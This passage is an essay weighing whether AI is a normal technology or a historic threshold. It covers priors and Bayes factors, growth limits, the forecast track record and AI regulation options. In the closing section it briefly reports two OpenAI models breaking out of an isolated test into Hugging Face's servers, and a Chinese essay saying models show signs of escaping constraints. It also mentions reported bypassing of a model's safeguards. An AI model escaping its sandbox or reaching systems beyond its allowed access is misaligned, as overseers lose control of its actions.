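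Ord's best point is that MacAskill's method puts the probability of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century near zero, both before and after anyone looks at the evidence. That is hard to believe in a world with thousands of nuclear weapons.

MacAskill and Ord also estimate different things, since MacAskill estimates how likely it is that particular people are among the most influential ever, while Ord estimates how likely a certain kind of event is. The claim that AI will start a new period is about an event, so Ord's approach suits it better. MacAskill's tiny figure counts only against the much stronger claim that this century will determine everything after it.

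### How much should evidence change the odds?

Evidence changes a starting estimate by a multiplier called the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

According to MacAskill, a medical trial that barely reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. In the 2019 post, he supposes that people in one ordinary century out of a hundred would have evidence of a turning point as persuasive as ours, which gives a Bayes factor of 100. If it were one ordinary century in ten, the factor would be only 10.

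If the starting chance is 1 in 3,000, the odds are 1 to 2,999. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 raises the odds to 100 to 2,999, a probability of about 3 percent.

| Claim | Starting chance | With a Bayes factor of 10 | With a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people, with 100 trillion to come (MacAskill) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
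| This is the most important century, counted in years (deBoer) | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3 percent | 3 percent |
| A pivotal event happens this century, counted in lives (Ord) | 5 percent | 34 percent | 84 percent |
| A change as large as farming or industry comes in our lifetime (Alexander) | 30 percent | 81 percent | 98 percent |

The same evidence can therefore leave one person certain that nothing special is happening and another nearly certain that something is. Alexander's 30 percent, in the last row, already takes account of how fast the economy has grown, so anyone who starts there can't use fast growth as evidence again.

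None of the starting figures is reliable enough to settle the question. MacAskill put his final estimate for the most influential century between 0.1 and 1 percent and called it "very made-up". Good evidence can also outweigh almost any starting figure. Alexander points out that only 0.05 percent of people are born in Los Angeles, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. One of deBoer's readers made a similar objection, comparing his argument to citing airlines' safety record after a wing has come off.

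The evidence about AI is not clear-cut, but it has grown since deBoer wrote in 2024 that people used AI mainly for mediocre student essays and fantasy football logos. An AI solving a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes is at least some of the unusual evidence he asked for.

### Growth that can't go on

Even if AI turns out to be unimportant, we may still be living in an unusual time. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, points out that growth of a few percent a year seems normal only because it has lasted longer than anyone's memory. If output grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would multiply by

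1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky divides a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, and gets about 5 × 10^69 atoms. Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Going beyond the galaxy wouldn't help, because even light would cover less than a tenth of the distance to the galaxy's edge in that time. Energy might run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

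An obvious objection is that growth doesn't have to use more material, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky replies with an extreme case. Suppose the best second of your life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy became a person who felt that way every second of the year. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would pass that level of value in about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) He accepts that this is not a mathematical proof, but it makes 10,000 more years of such growth very hard to believe.

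So growth will almost certainly slow eventually, and today's rate will prove rare in human history. The argument doesn't show that growth will break from its trend this century, or that AI would be the cause. Karnofsky sees three possible futures: growth fades, a disaster ends it, or it explodes and reaches the limits much sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years. Growth could also fade too gradually for anyone to notice a break. If the rate halved every century, from 2 percent to 1 percent and so on, output would level off at a little over 50 times its present size.

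The odds that growth at today's rate will end soon depend on how one estimates them. If it were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1 percent. By Laplace's rule, something that has lasted two centuries has a 1 in 4 chance of ending in the next.

Some readers told Karnofsky that a limit thousands of years away had nothing to do with them. He answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that the long view makes people slower to dismiss strange futures. That is a good reason to keep an open mind about AI, but it is not evidence about when such futures might arrive.

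### Who has been wrong about AI?

MacAskill's suspicion of his own reasoning is justified only if people tend to exaggerate. His 2019 post lists technologies whose dangers many people overestimated, including the bicycle, the train and genetically modified crops. He calls these examples anecdotes and would like someone to study how often people overreact and underreact to new technology. Both matter because people can exaggerate a technology's dangers and still be right that it is important, as they were with the train.

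Some predictions about AI have been exaggerated. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately chooses the loudest claims, which are probably less accurate than most.

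A broader comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), gives nearly the opposite result. It scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table combines some of these results with the grades Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

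| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054 | It did so in September 2026 |
| Todd | 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
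| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company reaches $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | Anthropic was at about $65 billion |
| *AI 2027* | 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so the overall result supports his view, but he considers most of his errors too cautious. He attributes one of them to treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test more like a rise from 10 to 12 percent. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

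Some sceptics' predictions were no better. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make great progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

These results weaken the idea that people who expect a lot from AI are merely caught up in the excitement of their time. Since 2024, forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too low than too high. But most of these forecasts are about test scores and revenue. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The record therefore supports bold forecasts about AI's abilities and cautious ones about its effects on society, at least over a year or two.

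People in or close to the AI companies still tend to give the earliest dates. Clark, at Anthropic, expects AI to design its own successors by December 2028. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The researchers who named 2054 for a major mathematical problem were far more cautious, but their date was far too late. Experts and superforecasters now agree closely about how disruptive AI will be by 2040, so the widest gap may be between people near the companies and everyone else.

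Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades suggest how much to discount the early dates. They found in February that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75 percent. The scenario has AI go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 75 percent of the pace, the same steps would happen between about August 2027 and December 2028. But they expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly from now on, which would delay these steps further.

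Todd's simpler rule is that things company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months. If the same rule applied to Clark's prediction, AI might not design its successors until the mid-2030s. But Todd checked the rule only against forecasts a few months ahead, and predictions about the next decade could be wrong by much more.

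## What should governments do under each view?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows which view is right. The view they adopt affects how early they act, whom they restrict and how much power they give the state. If AI is a normal technology, officials can usually wait for harm to appear and then write rules, as they did with cars. If it is a threshold, the first serious harm could be too large or permanent for them to wait. Thompson thinks the most urgent arguments about AI policy are really disagreements about how normal AI is. He can understand letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China if AI is normal, and stopping companies from selling dangerous models if it isn't.

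He himself thinks AI's effects on the economy look normal so far but its risks do not, because models develop abilities that even their makers didn't expect. These views are consistent because a company has to reorganise its work before AI makes it much more productive, but a criminal can use AI to attack the company without reorganising anything. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply of May 2026. They defend their position on misuse with a separate argument, about whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more and how well society prepares for it.

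### The price of restricting AI

Thompson calls for "extraordinary" regulation but doesn't define it. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It acts on harm that people expect, not harm that has already happened.
2. It restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, such as a company whose model a criminal might misuse.
3. It relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of the normal process of making laws.

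None of these points rules out a measure, but each means it needs stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary pre-release testing a mild intervention and export controls on chips a modest one.

Their main objection to going further is that the restrictions wouldn't hold. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. This was possible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. To keep a dangerous ability out of reach for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It might then want to approve every new release or control where researchers can move. A single breakthrough that made training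 cheaper could still make these controls ineffective.

They also point to the American government's attempt to control encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door so that it could always read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later decisions by the executive branch undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. This is a good example of officials misjudging a technology that has both good and bad uses, but it is weaker evidence about a technology whose misuse could kill millions of people.

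Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience. They want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want rewards for people who report flaws in software that no large technology company maintains. They propose guarding against biological attacks by screening synthetic biology orders better, tracking dangerous materials, and running exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Most of these measures would also be useful against attackers who don't use AI.

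Advocates of resilience admit that it has a political weakness. It needs money from the legislature and cooperation among many agencies, while the president can restrict a company with one order. They describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. A critic can fairly reply that resilience won't protect anyone if governments keep neglecting it.

### Harm that comes too fast or can't be repaired

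Resilience depends partly on recovery, and people can't recover from every harm. PHP's maintainers could send the same repair to every website, but nobody could cure people already infected with an engineered virus that way. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard access to all three. Their answer is strong on materials and equipment, but weaker on skill if Qi is right that AI makes unwritten know-how easy to copy.

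Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the case for stronger powers in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a data centre full of geniuses in that time. Until recently he mainly supported transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might have missed them. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do to computer security. He now wants the United States to regulate the most powerful models as it regulates aircraft:

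- Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

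According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, in which the evaluator couldn't block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

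Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The spending and revenue limits partly answer this criticism by exempting small competitors. But a competitor would still face the full cost of testing just as it grew large enough to challenge Anthropic.

Amodei's proposal is less extraordinary than it sounds when judged by Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks of an extraordinary policy. It would act before harm occurred, but Congress would have to pass it in the normal way. The second mark, that a policy targets someone not directly responsible for the harm, applies when a criminal misuses a model but not when a model escapes its developer's control, because the developer is then directly responsible.

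The main weakness of restriction is that an American law can't stop a foreign company from releasing an open-weight model. Amodei would respond by having governments deny advanced chips to rival countries and form a coalition of democracies with compatible rules. If rivals still caught up within months, the value of the policy would depend on how people used the delay. Software companies could repair flaws, but the delay would help little against a biological weapon unless governments used it to improve their defences. Restriction would therefore work best together with resilience.

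### The recall of June 2026

Two days after Amodei published his essay, the US Department of Commerce ordered his company, Anthropic, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for every customer. The company said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the risk was no different from that of other models on the market.

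The order had all three marks of an extraordinary intervention. Officials acted on a possible danger, restricted a developer instead of an attacker, and used executive power. The order was meant to improve security, but it also weakened some countries' defences by cutting off allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own critical systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan could cite the recall as an example of what they warned about. Amodei could reply that officials improvised because no law specified what they should test or when they could block a model. Ten days earlier, the administration had chosen a voluntary oversight system.

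### Preparing without committing

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI propose an approach for people who are unsure which view is right. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but do almost everything they can to be ready to regulate well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

- Transformative AI could arrive within ten years.
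- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks.
- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

They are wary of early rules because these go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because changing a number in a statute takes a new law.

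Most of their measures would place little burden on companies. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. They also want protection for whistleblowers, better security at AI companies, more government experts who can test models, and perhaps a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use these to punish its opponents.

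The plan is "radical" because of how much they would spend. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, the other 5 percent would justify the cost "a thousand times over". To break even on average, a $1 billion measure has to be worth $20 billion when it works. To repay its cost a thousand times over, it has to be worth $20 trillion, about a sixth of the world's yearly output. The $20 billion figure is easy to believe if AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution. The $20 trillion figure is believable for a measure that prevents a catastrophe, but not for one that slightly improves an agency's reports.

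One objection is that a government with more power to regulate will use it too readily. Winter and Bullock answer that Congress and the White House should supervise the agencies. The president's own administration ordered the June recall, which weakens this answer.

### Which policy is best?

An example shows how the choice of policy depends on the odds that each view is right. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. Each number is the total loss to society under a policy, including the harm it fails to prevent and the benefits it delays.

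| Policy | AI is a normal technology | AI is a threshold, and people can repair the harm | AI is a threshold, and some harm may be permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 140 |
| Build capacity | 2 | 22 | 72 |
| Restrict | 10 | 14 | 34 |

The last column adds a permanent loss of 1,000, with a chance of 10 percent if the government waits, 5 percent if it builds capacity and 2 percent if it restricts AI. If p is the chance that AI is a threshold, the expected cost of a policy is

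(1 − p) × cost if AI is normal + p × cost if AI is a threshold

The next table gives the cheapest policy at several values of p, with its expected cost in brackets.

| Chance that AI is a threshold | People can repair the harm | Some harm may be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Wait (0.8) | Wait (2.8) |
| 5 percent | Wait (2.0) | Build capacity (5.5) |
| 25 percent | Build capacity (7.0) | Restrict (16.0) |
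| 60 percent | Restrict (12.4) | Restrict (24.4) |

If people can repair the harm, building capacity is best when p is between 10 and 50 percent. If the harm could be permanent, that range drops to about 3 to 17 percent. Two people who agree on p can therefore want different policies if they disagree about whether the harm could be permanent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10 on Silver's scale by 2040. At those odds, building capacity has the lowest expected loss whether or not some harm may be permanent. The experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 9 or above, which includes changes as large as farming. If level 9 also counts as a threshold, restriction has the lowest expected loss when some harm may be permanent.

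Restriction can also cause permanent harm, because a government might use its control of AI to stay in power forever. If that adds a 1 percent chance of the permanent loss whether or not AI is a threshold, restriction becomes the best policy only when p is above 39 percent, up from 17 percent. And if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restrictions on AI soon fail, restriction might do no better than building capacity even if AI is a threshold. It would then never be the best policy, because it does worse than building capacity if AI is a normal technology.

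The example treats the decision as final, but a government that has built capacity can still restrict AI after learning more. This is the main attraction of radical optionality, though it works only if the evidence arrives before the harm.

### What both camps support

People don't have to settle the larger question to agree on some measures. Kapoor and Narayanan name three that both camps support:

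- transparency about how companies develop and test their models
- independent audits
- safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they test models for safety

In May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action on any of them. Several states had moved faster. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Winter and Bullock regard state laws as a reasonable substitute until Congress passes a national law.

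A person's view of AI doesn't always predict the policy they prefer. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence but wants governments to intervene, because he thinks companies that believe in it behave recklessly. Amodei wants stricter rules for AI but faster approval of new medicines, because he expects AI to produce far more of them. Approval now typically takes seven or eight years.

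### How officials describe AI

Some official language has moved toward the threshold view. In September 2026, the White House said Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is weak evidence of what they believe, because they were renaming existing technology, not predicting machines that far exceed people.

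Chinese official writing has become more specific about the danger. In July two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently to look for material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a commentary about the incident on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, described loss of control as a risk that more and more people consider real. It also insisted that refusing AI was not the answer. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing's AI safety framework includes a warning that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress.

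The strongest statement appeared in *Qiushi* itself on November 16. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on global AI governance, says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post cautions that the essay may reflect the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

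The warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about fragmented rules and poor countries' lack of access to AI. 青原 writes that no existing technology offers a ready model for governing AI, but also compares AI to earlier technological revolutions. A supporter of the normal-technology view could accept most of the recommended measures, including monitoring, early warning, emergency response and room for companies to experiment. The essay doesn't call for AI development to slow down.

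American AI policy has changed less than the words used to discuss it. On November 19 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "super intelligence" had "some bad elements", but said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one detail, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's short record of the meeting adds little.
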